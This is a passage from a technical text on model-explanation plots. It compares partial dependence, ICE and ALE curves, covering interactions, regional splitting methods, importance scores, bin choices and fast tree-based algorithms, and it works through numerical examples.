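No lender will ever receive an application from a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, so the credit-scoring model's predictions for such applicants affect nobody, and there is no reason to let them shape the curve for age. A 50-year-old with one year of employment may be just as rare in the training data, but the lender could start to receive such applications, for example from people who have recently immigrated. The lender would then use the model's predictions to decide who gets a loan, whether or not they are accurate. A PD curve averages these cases together with the impossible ones, so the lender would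 do better to query the model about them directly or to draw their ICE curves.

The analyst can also compare the model's behaviour on and off the data by averaging, for each bin, the slopes of the rows that belong there and, separately, the slopes of all the other rows. Between x1 = 3 and x1 = 4 in the four-row table, the average is 4 for the rows in the bin and 2 for the others. If the two averages agree in every bin, PD and ALE give the same curve. If they disagree, the cause may be a genuine interaction or a bad extrapolation, and further queries to the same model cannot distinguish between them.

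An analyst can check the model's predictions at unusual combinations of covariates against outcomes there. An engineer can run the simulation at those combinations, and a lender can look at whether its few unusual borrowers repaid their loans, and how. Without such outcomes, the analyst can fit a second model that is equally accurate on the training data and compare the two models' predictions in the empty regions. A large disagreement, like the one between Grömping's two forests, would show that the data do not determine the predictions there and that the PD curve depends partly on the choice of model. Agreement would not prove either model right, since both may share the same error.

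## Interactions: what a single curve can summarise

PD and ALE can disagree because the model extrapolates badly, but also because they estimate different quantities when dependent covariates interact. In that case, even with a correct model, the two estimates would converge to different curves with more data.

### A product of two correlated covariates

Apley and Zhu work out both curves for the model f = x1x2, where each covariate follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the correlation between them is ρ. The PD curve is

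PD(x1) = E[x1X2] = x1 × E[X2] = 0.

For ALE, the slope of the prediction along x1 is x2, and the average x2 among cases with X1 = z is ρz. Integrating ρz gives ½ρx1², which has a mean of ½ρ, so the centred curve is

ALE(x1) = (ρ/2)(x1² − 1).

The PD curve is flat whatever the correlation ρ, but the ALE curve for the same model is flat when ρ is zero, U-shaped when ρ is positive and an upside-down U when ρ is negative.

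Both curves are correct. Raising x1 increases the prediction when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative, and these effects cancel over the whole population, as the PD curve shows. With a correlation of 0.8, however, cases at x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.6, and almost all of them have a positive x2, so raising x1 increases nearly all their predictions. For cases at x1 = −2, raising x1 lowers nearly all the predictions.

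Adding the mean prediction to the ALE curves for both covariates gives (ρ/2)(x1² + x2²). This sum accounts for a share 1 − (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²) of the variance in the predictions, which is 55% at a correlation of 0.5 and 98% at 0.9. The PD curves account for none of the variance. But the sum can be badly wrong for an unusual case. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, with a correlation of 0.9, it gives 3.6, while the model predicts −4.

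Apley and Zhu think the ALE curve is arguably more revealing than the PD curve when the correlation is large and positive, but they call the debate largely academic because they advise against reading either curve alone. The two-covariate effect is x1x2 under PD and x1x2 − (ρ/2)(x1² + x2²) under ALE. Both contain the same product, and the methods differ only in how much of the model they assign to main effects.

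### Three kinds of curve for the four-row table

The table below puts the curves for the four-row example side by side. The ALE column gives the running sums before centring.

| x1 | PD | ALE | ICE, row 1 | ICE, row 2 | ICE, row 3 | ICE, row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

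An ICE curve shows the model's predictions for one row as x1 varies. If row 2 had an x1 of 3, the model would predict 6. The PD curve averages these predictions over the whole dataset. If all four rows had an x1 of 3, the predictions would average 7.5. The ALE curve is best read one interval at a time. Its rise of 3 between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3 is the average change in prediction across that interval for the rows whose x1 already falls in it, here only row 3.

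The ALE curve takes one step from each ICE line in turn, from row 1 to row 4, while the PD curve averages all four lines at every step. Both reach 10 at x1 = 4, but only because each of the four equal bins happens to contain one row. Between x1 = 1 and x1 = 4, PD rises by 7.5 and ALE by 9. Row 1's prediction would rise by 3, so neither curve is a useful guide to that row.

### Keeping the shape of a factor

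PD keeps the shape of one factor in a product even when the covariates are dependent, a property called multiplicative recovery. For the model g(x1) × h(x_other), the PD curve is g(x1) times the mean of h, which is a constant.

The slope of the ALE curve at x1 = z is

g′(z) × E[h(X_other) | X1 = z],

where g′ is the slope of g. If the covariates are independent, the second term is the same at every z, and ALE also recovers the shape of g. If they are dependent, the second term usually changes with z and bends the curve. Independence is the only general guarantee, although ALE also keeps the shape in the special case where the average of h happens to stay the same as x1 changes.

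Multiplicative recovery is a weaker property than it seems, because the constant factor can be zero or negative. In the normal example, g(x1) is a rising straight line, but the PD curve is flat because the average of x2 is zero. If that average were slightly negative, the PD curve would fall.

Apley and Zhu's doubt about the value of this property for dependent covariates seems justified. The shape of g is useful to a reader who wants to know the model's formula, but understanding how the prediction responds for the cases that occur at each value of x1 also requires the other factor.

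### ALE averages interactions too

ALE is resistant to correlation between covariates but not to interactions. Like PD, it averages away differences in slope, though only among rows in the same bin. In the normal example, the slopes have a variance of 1 across the whole dataset, and PD averages away all of this variation. ALE averages away only the variation among rows with the same x1, where the variance is 1 − ρ². This is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, but at a correlation of zero it is 1, the same as for PD.

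ALE therefore hides less of an interaction than partial dependence does when the two covariates are closely related, but just as much when they are independent, as in the boosted-tree example where the slopes cancel.

In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) fitted a random forest to hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour and drop around noon and in the afternoon. On other days the pattern is roughly the opposite. The ALE curve for the hour of the day shows neither pattern properly, because every bin contains both kinds of day.

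An ALE plot also has no obvious equivalent of the ICE curves that would reveal the problem. Herbinger and colleagues instead draw a box plot of the individual rows' slopes in each interval. If a box extends from clearly negative to clearly positive values, the average slope describes few of the rows.

### Plotting two covariates together

When two covariates interact, we can plot their effect together. Apley and Zhu plot the hour and the weather for their neural network that predicts bicycle rentals, where the weather is rated from 1 (good) to 4 (bad). The second-order ALE surface, which leaves out the main effects, runs from about −50 to +60 rentals. That range is almost as wide as the range of the weather's main effect, so a single curve for the weather leaves out much of how it affects the predictions.

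With the main effects added back, the plot shows that bad weather reduces predicted rentals at every hour, and most at rush hour. Apley and Zhu suggest that a model that multiplies the two effects might fit better.

Two-covariate plots work well when the analyst knows which pair to look at. The heart-disease model has 55 pairs, and analysts commonly choose among them using the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008. For a pair of covariates, it measures the share of the variance in their joint PD surface that the sum of their separate PD curves does not explain. An interaction among three covariates may not be fully visible in any two-covariate plot.

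The H-statistic can rank interactions in the wrong order, because its denominator includes the main effects. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) tested it in *REPID* on simulated data with a correctly specified linear model. When the main effects were small, the statistic was close to 1 for two interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other. The statistic also has PD's extrapolation problem.

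### Splitting the data until the curves agree

REPID, short for "regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection", keeps one covariate on the horizontal axis and divides the rows into groups with similar ICE curves. Britton's VINE had already grouped ICE curves by their slopes and then looked for a rule to describe each group, but the rules could overlap and some groups still mixed quite different curves. REPID looks for the rules directly, in the way that a decision tree does:

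1. Subtract from each ICE curve its own mean over the grid, so that only its shape remains.
2. Measure how much the curves in a group disagree. At each grid value, add up the squared distances between the centred curves and their average, then sum over the grid.
3. For every other covariate and every possible cut-off, divide the group in two and add the disagreement within the two parts.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total and repeat the search within each part.

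If c_i is the centred ICE curve for row i and c̄ is the average of these curves in group G, the disagreement in step 2 is

R(G) = Σ_k Σ_i [c_i(x_k) − c̄(x_k)]²,

where k runs over the grid and i over the rows in G. If the plotted covariate has no interactions, all the centred curves coincide and R is zero. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions that involve the plotted covariate, so main effects cannot mislead it as they mislead the H-statistic.

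In the four-row table, the centred curve for each row is x2(x1 − 2.5), and R is 25 for the whole dataset. Splitting between x2 = 2 and x2 = 3 leaves 2.5 in each half, which reduces the total by 80% to 5. Either of the other two splits leaves a total of 10. The single PD line with a slope of 2.5 becomes two regional lines with slopes of 1.5 and 3.5, each closer to the rows it describes.

Herbinger and colleagues give a larger example with 500 simulated rows and the formula

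Y = 0.2X1 − 8X2 + 8X2 × 1(X1 > 0) + 16X2 × 1(X3 = 0) + noise.

The slope along X2 is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on X1 and X3. These four cases are about equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for every row. REPID split the ICE curves of a random forest first by X3, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement between them, and then split both halves by X1, which removed another 14% of the original disagreement. The resulting four groups matched the four cases.

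For a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then levels off. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare, which removed 64% of the disagreement. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between infancy and age 20 to 30. For women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, that chance is high at any age.

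### Regions for several covariates at once

REPID finds a different set of regions for each plotted covariate, which is confusing when an analyst plots several. It also depends on ICE curves, so it can group rows by predictions at points far from the data. A later method from the same research group, GADGET ("generalized additive decomposition of global effects"), addresses both problems. It adds up the disagreement for all covariates of interest and chooses splits that reduce the total. It can measure disagreement between centred ICE curves, between the slopes within each ALE interval, or between SHAP values.

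For the bicycle forest, the ALE version of GADGET made one split, between working days and other days. This removed 88% of the disagreement for hour and working day combined.

Herbinger and colleagues also applied the PD version to data on 3,373 defendants in the United States, using a model that predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, rates a person as likely to commit a violent crime. The PD plots show slightly higher average risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age, at about 32, and by number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the disagreement. The gap by ethnicity was small among older defendants with few previous crimes and among younger ones with many. It was larger in the other two groups, where an auditor who looked only at the average would underestimate it. These results describe a model of COMPAS scores,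 not COMPAS itself.

The PD version can split the data when the ALE version does not. Suppose the model is x1x2 and many rows lie along the line x2 = x1. The ICE curves have very different slopes, so the PD version splits the data. Within a narrow ALE interval, however, all the rows have nearly the same slope, so the ALE version does not split them.

Correlation can also make the PD version split on the wrong covariate. In one simulation, the slope along x1 was 3 when x3 was positive and −3 otherwise, so the correct split was at x3 = 0. With a neural network and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x3, the PD version split first on x1 in 30% of the repetitions, while the ALE version always split first on x3. At correlations of 0.7 or less, both versions always split first on x3. However, the ALE version tends to split too often. In a simulation with five true regions, it found a median of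 seven for boosted trees and nine for a random forest, while the PD version found a median of five.

A split may also reflect an interaction that exists only in the fitted model. Herbinger and colleagues therefore suggest a screening step called PINT, which refits the model many times to shuffled outcomes and keeps a covariate only if its curves disagree more in the original model than in about 95% of the refitted ones. Unlike the line-up test for ICE plots, the shuffling removes the main effects along with the interactions, and they call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. For a spam classifier with 57 covariates, a preliminary filter and PINT left only 12 to plot.

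Regional plots have other limits:

- The analyst decides when to stop. A few regions are easy to read but leave some disagreement, while many regions bring back the clutter of an ICE plot.
- Some interactions change smoothly and have no natural cut-off. In the four-row table, the curves agree completely only when every row has its own region.
- The search looks one split ahead. If the slope along x1 is positive when x2 and x3 have the same sign and negative otherwise, splitting on either one alone may achieve nothing, and the search can stop before it finds the pattern.
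- Decision trees are unstable, so slightly different data can produce different regions, and so can another model that predicts equally well.

### From curves to importance scores

Analysts often want to rank covariates as well as plot them. Greenwell and colleagues score each covariate by the standard deviation of its PD curve. In the normal example, this score is zero for both covariates, even though the prediction depends only on them. Two papers from 2025 propose scores that do not miss interactions in this way.

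In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) take the standard deviation of each ICE curve before averaging, rather than after, so rising and falling curves cannot cancel. They also report how much the standard deviations vary between curves.

They tested the scores on the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used to show cancellation, 0.2X1 − 5X2 + 10X2 × 1(X3 ≥ 0), without the noise:

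| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-based | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| ICE-based, average | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| ICE-based, variation between curves | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

The PD-based score puts X1 first, although X1 matters least. The ICE-based average corrects this. The last row is a less reliable sign of interaction. Half of X2's ICE curves rise and half fall, but the value for X2 is zero because all the curves are equally steep.

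Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of function that the ICE-based average is at least as large as the PD-based score. A gap between the two scores is evidence of an interaction, but the comparison can't provide evidence against one. The model in the four-row table is a pure interaction, yet both scores are 3.23 because every ICE line rises and nothing cancels. Palar and colleagues suggest that equal scores mean no interaction, but their own theorem on products also implies that scores can be equal when there is one.

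The practical gain was modest in their largest example, a surrogate model of the drag on an aerofoil (the cross-section of a wing) with nine inputs. The same four inputs had the highest PD, ICE and SHAP scores. The scores differed for the lower-surface parameters. Increasing one of these raises drag when the wing is tilted upwards and lowers it at smaller angles, so its PD curve is nearly flat and its PD-based score is too low. The method assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful here because the shape parameters come from 510 existing aerofoils.

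Zhu and Apley designed their scores for correlated covariates. One score, intermediate between the variance of the ALE curve and the path-based score, adds a covariate's pairwise interactions to its main effect and takes the variance of the sum. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.9, PD gives zero, the variance of the ALE curve is 0.41 and the pairwise score is 0.60. With independent covariates, the variance of the ALE curve is also zero, but the pairwise score is 1. An analyst who used only the variance of the ALE curve in the independent case would therefore make the same mistake as with PD.

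Other scores for correlated covariates have problems even when the model has no interactions. Suppose the model is b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x3, and the standard normal covariates x1 and x2 have a correlation of ρ. Methods that vary x1 only within its conditional distribution give it a score proportional to b1²(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.95 this is less than a tenth of b1², so x3 could rank higher with a much smaller coefficient. Conditional Shapley values assign x2 a score of ρ²b1²/4 even if b2 is zero, when the model ignores x2. The ALE-based scores are then correctly b1² for x1 and zero for x2.

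Zhu and Apley report that the path-based score ranks covariates much as SHAP-style and shuffling-based scores do when the model extrapolates well. When the model extrapolates badly, the path-based ranking is closer to the known correct ranking, and it varies less from one training sample to the next when those samples are small.

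## Grid resolution and the number of model queries

For all three plots, the analyst chooses how finely to divide the range of the plotted covariate. In PD and ICE, this choice affects only how much of the curve is visible, but in ALE it changes the curve itself. A finer grid also requires more queries in PD and ICE, which need a new set for each grid value, whereas ALE needs two queries per row however many bins there are.

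### Grids for PD and ICE

The height of a PD or ICE curve at one grid value does not depend on the other grid values. An analyst can therefore start with ten values, look at the plot and add more where the curve seems to bend, without recomputing the first ten. Plots usually connect the computed points with straight lines, which can hide changes in the curve between grid values.

Wettenstein and colleagues describe a model of television ratings in which viewing peaks sharply between 11:30 and 13:00. A grid with values at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses the peak. Some effects are too narrow for almost any regular grid to capture. For example, a fraud model might learn that customers who leave their salary at a form's default value of 60,000 are more likely to commit fraud, and even 1,000 grid values could miss an effect at that one point.

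Many users keep their software's default grid. In version 1.5 of the Python library scikit-learn, the function *partial_dependence* uses 100 grid values by default, between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the covariate. These values are equally spaced in Debian's copy of the version 1.2.1 source file, *_partial_dependence.py*. The default plot therefore omits the lowest and highest 5% of the covariate's values. This removes some unreliable stretches of the curve, but an examiner who wants to know how a credit-scoring model treats the oldest applicants would have to widen the range.

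The alternative to equal spacing is to put the grid values at quantiles, so that equal numbers of rows lie between neighbouring values. Suppose 95 of 100 applicants earn less than $100,000 and the other five have incomes scattered up to $1 million. If ten grid values are equally spaced between zero and $1 million, nearly all of them lie above $100,000, where there are only five applicants. If they are placed at quantiles, nearly all of them lie below $100,000, but the plot shows little of what happens above it.

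### Why the bins change an ALE curve

Each increment of an ALE curve averages over the rows in one bin, so moving the bin edges changes both the rows in the average and the points at which the analyst queries the model. In the four-row table, edges at 0, 2 and 4 put rows 1 and 2 in one bin and rows 3 and 4 in the other. The predictions for rows 1 and 2 change by 2 and 4 across the lower bin, an average of 3. The predictions for rows 3 and 4 change by 6 and 8 across the upper bin, an average of 7. The running sums of these averages are 3 and 10.

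The table below compares these sums with those for four bins and for a single bin, with straight lines between the edges.

| x1 | Four bins | Two bins | One bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ALE curve bends less as the bins get wider, and with one bin it is a straight line with a slope of 2.5, like the PD line. The slopes match because a single bin contains every row, so its increment is the average change in prediction when the analyst moves the whole dataset from the lowest edge to the highest, which is also the difference between the PD values at the two ends. Widening the bins therefore moves ALE towards PD, including its extrapolation. With four bins, no query is more than one unit from its row. With two bins, the analyst has to query row 2 at x1 = 0, two units away, and with one bin, row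 4 at x1 = 0, four units away.

Narrow bins keep the queries close to the data but leave few rows to average. If the slopes of the rows in a bin have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s divided by the square root of the number of rows, so using four times as many bins roughly doubles the error in each estimated slope. In the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used to show cancellation, the slopes along X2 are −5 or +5 with equal probability, so the correct average is zero. With 100 rows and 20 bins, a typical bin holds five rows, whose average slope can only be ±1, ±3 or ±5. Some of these errors cancel when the analyst adds up the increments, so the curve may still end near the right height, but its small bumps are sampling noise.

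### Equal-width bins, quantile bins and empty bins

With bins of equal width, some may contain no rows. In the income example, the first of ten equal-width bins would contain 95 applicants, leaving five for the other nine, so at least four bins would be empty. The running sum must still include an increment for each empty bin, and zero is the wrong value. If the four-row table had eight bins, each half a unit wide, four would be empty, and setting their increments to zero would make the curve rise by 5 instead of 10.

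The analyst can instead merge an empty bin with its neighbour or borrow a slope from nearby bins. For a single covariate, the quantile edges that Apley and Zhu use leave no bin empty. When many rows share the same value, several quantiles coincide and there are fewer bins than the analyst asked for. The hour of the day, for example, takes only 24 values, so asking for 100 quantile bins produces at most 24.

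Quantile edges make bins wide where data are scarce. The top tenth of the 100 applicants includes five who earn less than $100,000 and one who earns about $1 million. To compute the last increment, the analyst must query the model about all ten with income set to $1 million. ALE avoids queries far from applicants' actual incomes only where the data are dense enough for narrow bins.

With two covariates, grid cells can be empty even when their edges are set at quantiles. The ALEPlot package fills each empty cell using the ten nearest occupied cells, or fewer if a smaller number already contains 10% of the training rows.

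Apley and Zhu used 100 bins for the bicycle data, which have 17,393 rows. In a much smaller dataset, 100 bins could leave only a few rows in each. It is sensible to draw the curve with two or three different numbers of bins and trust only the features that appear in all of them.

### DALE: gradients instead of differences

For a model with smooth predictions, such as most neural networks, there is a way to change the bins without querying the model again. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, replace each difference between bin edges with the slope of the prediction at the row itself. The name stands for "differential accumulated local effects". With bins of width w, the uncentred curve is

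DALE(x) = w × Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ∂f/∂x1 (row i),

where the inner sum covers the n_k rows in bin k and the outer sum runs up to the bin that contains x. In the four-row table, the slope along x1 equals x2, so the four slopes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With edges at 0, 2 and 4, the averages are 1.5 and 3.5. Multiplying by the width of 2 and adding up gives 3 and 10, as before. To try four bins, the analyst only has to regroup the same four slopes.

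DALE computes every slope at an observed row, so widening the bins no longer moves the queries away from the data. The software that trains neural networks can also compute the slopes for all covariates in one pass through the network. Gkolemis and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as one evaluation per row, whereas ALE needs two queries per row for each covariate. They timed both methods on a network with about 710,000 parameters that predicts bicycle rentals. ALE took 0.85 seconds for one covariate and 10.9 seconds for all 11, while DALE took 1.17 and 1.39 seconds. In an artificial example with 100,000 rows, 100 covariates and a larger network, ALE took 15 minutes and DALE a few seconds.

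They also tested how well each method works with wide bins, using the hour of the day in the same network. The table gives the error relative to a curve with 200 bins. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and a flat line at that curve's average height would have an error of 1.

| Number of bins | ALE | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

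DALE is clearly more stable here, but the test's equal-width bins put ALE at a disadvantage. The hour takes only 24 values, so at least 176 of the 200 bins used for the reference curve contain no rows. Apley and Zhu place bin edges at quantiles, which fall on whole hours, and their ALE curve for a different network shows both rush-hour peaks. Some of ALE's error in the table may therefore come from the placement of the bin edges rather than the use of differences.

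Gradients also have a drawback, because the slope at a row may not represent the whole bin. If the model for the four-row table were x1², the differences across the four bins would be 1, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to the correct rise of 16. The slopes at the rows would be 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20. In an additive model, ALE recovers the effect exactly at the bin edges, but DALE does so only if the effect is a straight line within each bin or the errors cancel. The errors largely cancel when many rows are spread evenly through each bin. However, DALE could completely miss a steep jump between two rows.

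DALE is also unsuitable for random forests and boosted trees, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere. It is not a black-box method, because it computes gradients using the internal workings of a network. An analyst who can only query the model could approximate the slopes by small differences, but Gkolemis and colleagues note that this would cancel the reduction in computing time.

### RHALE: choosing the widths automatically

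DALE still leaves the number of bins to the analyst, and sometimes no single width is right because the curve needs narrow bins where it turns sharply and wide ones where it is straight. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that chooses a separate width for each bin.

The algorithm uses the variance of the slopes within each bin. Slopes can vary because interactions give different slopes to rows with the same value of x1, and because the average slope can change as x1 moves across the bin. Only the change in the average slope is an error caused by the bin being too wide. If we multiply each bin's variance by its width and sum the results, the part that comes from interactions has the same total wherever we place the edges. Choosing the edges that minimise this sum therefore keeps the average slope as steady as possible within each bin.

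That rule alone would favour very narrow bins, so the algorithm gives a discount to bins with many rows. It minimises

Σ_k (1 − α × n_k/n) × (variance of slopes in bin k) × (width of bin k),

subject to a minimum number of rows per bin. Gkolemis and colleagues suggest a value of 0.2 for α and a minimum of one-twentieth of the dataset. The algorithm computes the gradients once and then searches the possible edges systematically. With up to about 100 candidate bins, this takes a couple of seconds, whatever the size of the dataset.

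In one test, the average slope was 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 on five successive stretches of x1 between 0 and 1. Two of these stretches were only 0.05 wide, while the last covered half the range. Gkolemis and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, drawing 500 rows each time. RHALE placed narrow bins around the two short stretches and covered most of the last half with one bin. It estimated the average slope and the spread more accurately than any number of equal-width bins did. Because x1 was uniformly distributed, quantile bins would have been nearly the same as equal-width ones and would probably have done no better.

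RHALE's advantage was smaller on real data. The test used a neural network that predicts house prices in California, and compared curves from 1,000 rows with a reference curve from all 15,639 training rows. RHALE did nearly as well as the best choice of equal-width bins. That is still useful, because an analyst with only 1,000 rows would not know which choice was best.

A RHALE plot also shows how much the slopes vary among rows. It has a band around the curve, based on the standard deviation of the slopes, and a lower panel showing the distribution of slopes in each bin. For the formula with slopes of −5 and +5, the algorithm chooses a single bin. The average curve is flat, but the band extends along the lines 5X2 and −5X2, and the lower panel has two clusters. The band shows variation among rows, not a margin of error for the average.

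The minimum bin size limits how much detail RHALE can show. With the suggested setting, a spike that affects fewer than 5% of the rows cannot have a bin to itself, so RHALE could flatten the kind of spike that Wettenstein and colleagues worry about.

### Counting the queries

With n rows and K grid values or bins, PD and ICE take K × n queries. For ALE, each row belongs to one bin and needs one query at each edge of that bin, so the total is 2n. For a pair of covariates, PD evaluates every row at every point of a K by K grid, which takes K² × n queries. Second-order ALE evaluates each row only at the four corners of its own cell, which takes 4n.

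With 10,000 rows and K = 50, the totals are:

| Plot | PD | ALE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covariate | 500,000 | 20,000 | 25 |
| Two covariates | 25,000,000 | 40,000 | 625 |

The number of model queries ALE needs does not depend on K. An analyst with more data will often want a finer grid. If K grows in proportion to n, the number of queries for a PD curve grows with the square of n, while the number for ALE grows only in proportion to n. A2D2E's query count, by contrast, doubles with every covariate added to the model.

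The difference in query counts between PD and ALE matters most when an analyst screens many pairs of covariates. Plotting all 55 pairs in the heart-disease model on a 20-by-20 grid would take about 26 million queries with PD and about 260,000 with ALE.

Apley and Zhu timed both methods on a laptop with the bicycle data and K = 100. A PD curve for one covariate took about 5 seconds and an ALE curve took less than 1. For a pair of covariates, PD took about 8 minutes and ALE still took less than 1 second. The difference hardly matters for single curves of a fast model, but for pairs, the wait for PD limits how many an analyst can explore.

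The query counts also don't reflect that PD's 500,000 predictions contain 10,000 ICE curves, which can reveal interactions hidden by the averaging in both PD and ALE.

### Averaging over fewer rows

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries for PD is to average over a sample of the rows. With K = 50, a sample of 400 rows takes 20,000 queries, the same as ALE on all 10,000. The loss of accuracy depends on the interactions between the plotted covariate and the others. If there are none, all the ICE curves are parallel, and a single row gives the right shape. If the ICE curves differ in shape, the sample has to be large enough to represent them.

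Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, tested samples of 50 and 100 rows on boosted-tree models of 96 datasets. They used PD to split each model into main effects and interactions, then measured the average size of the most important ones. With 50 rows, at least some of these sizes differed from the full-data result by more than 30% in 18 datasets. With 100 rows, this happened in nine. Small samples are therefore often enough, but not reliably so. Liu and colleagues suggest checking by comparing the result from 100 rows with the result from 200.

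ALE can also use a sample, but it loses more precision than PD because it divides the rows among the bins. With a sample of 400 rows, PD averages 400 predictions at every grid value, while ALE with 50 bins has only eight rows for each increment. Sampling does not prevent extrapolation, because the smaller set of queries still includes combinations far from the data.

Partial dependence for a pair of covariates on a 50 by 50 grid takes 250,000 queries even with a sample of only 100 rows, about six times as many as second-order ALE takes on all 10,000 rows.

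### Friedman's weighted traversal

For models made of decision trees, an analyst can avoid most of the queries by using a shortcut that Friedman proposed in 2001, which reads the trees directly. To find the height of the curve at one value of x1, the algorithm starts at the top of a tree and moves down. At a split on x1, the algorithm follows the branch that the grid value belongs to. At a split on another covariate, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. It then adds up the predictions at the ends of the branches, each multiplied by its weight. The calculation uses the counts stored in the tree instead of rows of data.

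The result can differ from the true PD curve. Suppose a tree fitted to the four-row table splits first on x1 at 2.5. On the low side it then splits on x2 at 1.5, and on the high side it splits on x2 at 3.5. Each row ends up in a leaf of its own:

| Leaf | Prediction | Weight in the traversal | Share of all rows with x2 in the leaf's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 2.5, x2 ≤ 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
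| x1 ≤ 2.5, x2 > 1.5 | 4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x1 > 2.5, x2 ≤ 3.5 | 9 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x1 > 2.5, x2 > 3.5 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

PD uses the shares in the last column, which gives 3.25 when x1 is low and 10.75 when it is high. The traversal gives 2.5 and 12.5 because its weights are based only on the rows that reached each split. On the low side, those are rows 1 and 2, which also have low values of x2. The traversal therefore averages over a conditional distribution, and its two values are exactly the average predictions among rows with low and high x1. An M plot has the same values and the same omitted variable bias.

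A tree with the same predictions everywhere could split on x2 first and then on x1, and the traversal would give the correct 3.25 and 10.75. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP values that use the same weighting. When covariates are dependent, two trees with identical predictions can receive different explanations, and the error may not disappear as the data grow. The traversal produced differences of more than 30% on 33 of the 96 datasets they tested, so it did worse than plain averaging over 50 rows.

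One example uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the exact calculation, the interaction between age and family role slightly raises the prediction for husbands of prime working age, but is close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The traversal gives zero for both, which would suggest that age affects the two groups in the same way.

Analysts may use this approximation without realising it. By default, scikit-learn draws an average curve with the traversal for every model type that supports it, including its regression random forests and gradient-boosting models, and uses plain averaging for the rest. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the two methods give the same values in practice, up to a constant, for two of the gradient-boosting models if the starting prediction is constant. The four-row tree is a counterexample, since the curve rises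 by 10 with the traversal and by 7.5 with averaging. An analyst with correlated covariates should select the "brute" option, which averages over the rows.

### FastPD and Woodelf++

Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, FastPD, is slower than the traversal but gives exactly the same answer as plain averaging, in far less time. It uses the fact that a tree's PD value is a sum over leaves:

PD(x1) = Σ (prediction of the leaf) × (share of rows whose other covariates fit the leaf),

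where the sum includes only the leaves whose range for x1 contains the grid value. The shares do not depend on the grid value. FastPD therefore passes the rows through each tree once, ignoring the splits on x1, and records how many could reach each leaf. After that, each grid value requires only a look-up. The work grows with n + K instead of n × K.

In a test with 8,000 rows, seven covariates and 20 small trees, plain averaging took almost four hours to compute the PD functions for every subset of the covariates at every row. FastPD took 1.3 seconds. Its memory use grows quickly with tree depth, so it works best on boosted trees, which are usually shallow.

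Woodelf++, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a logical formula, a list of conditions that a row either meets or fails. It calculates PD from how often the rows meet these conditions. The table shows run times for a model of 100 trees on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 covariates. Each PD time covers the curves for all the covariates, and the time for pairs covers every pair. All times are for ordinary processors, and the scikit-learn times are for plain averaging.

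| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| PD, 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| PD at every split threshold | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| PD for pairs, 5 values each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

Woodelf++ is about six times as fast as FastPD on this dataset. Part of that gap may come from the software, since FastPD runs in R and Woodelf++ in Python. The difference from scikit-learn is far too large for software to explain. FastPD and Woodelf++ both take almost the same time for 100 grid values as for five. Friedman's traversal is even faster, at 3.3 seconds for five grid values in scikit-learn, but it is approximate.

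At such speeds, an analyst doesn't need a regular grid. A tree's prediction changes only when a covariate crosses one of the tree's split thresholds, so a PD curve for a tree ensemble is a series of flat steps. Wettenstein and colleagues evaluate the curve at every threshold and call the result a full PDP. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, this takes only 66 points and puts every step at its exact position, while a grid of 100 equally spaced values misplaces some steps. A full PDP would also show the spike at the default salary of 60,000, if the model had learned it. The extra detail describes the fitted model, so a narrow step may reflect overfitting.

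These algorithms remove most of ALE's speed advantage for tree ensembles. They still extrapolate, because they compute the same average over the same unlikely combinations. They also need the splits and leaf values of every tree, so they are not black-box methods. An analyst cannot use them on a neural network, or on a model that another company hosts and that returns only predictions.

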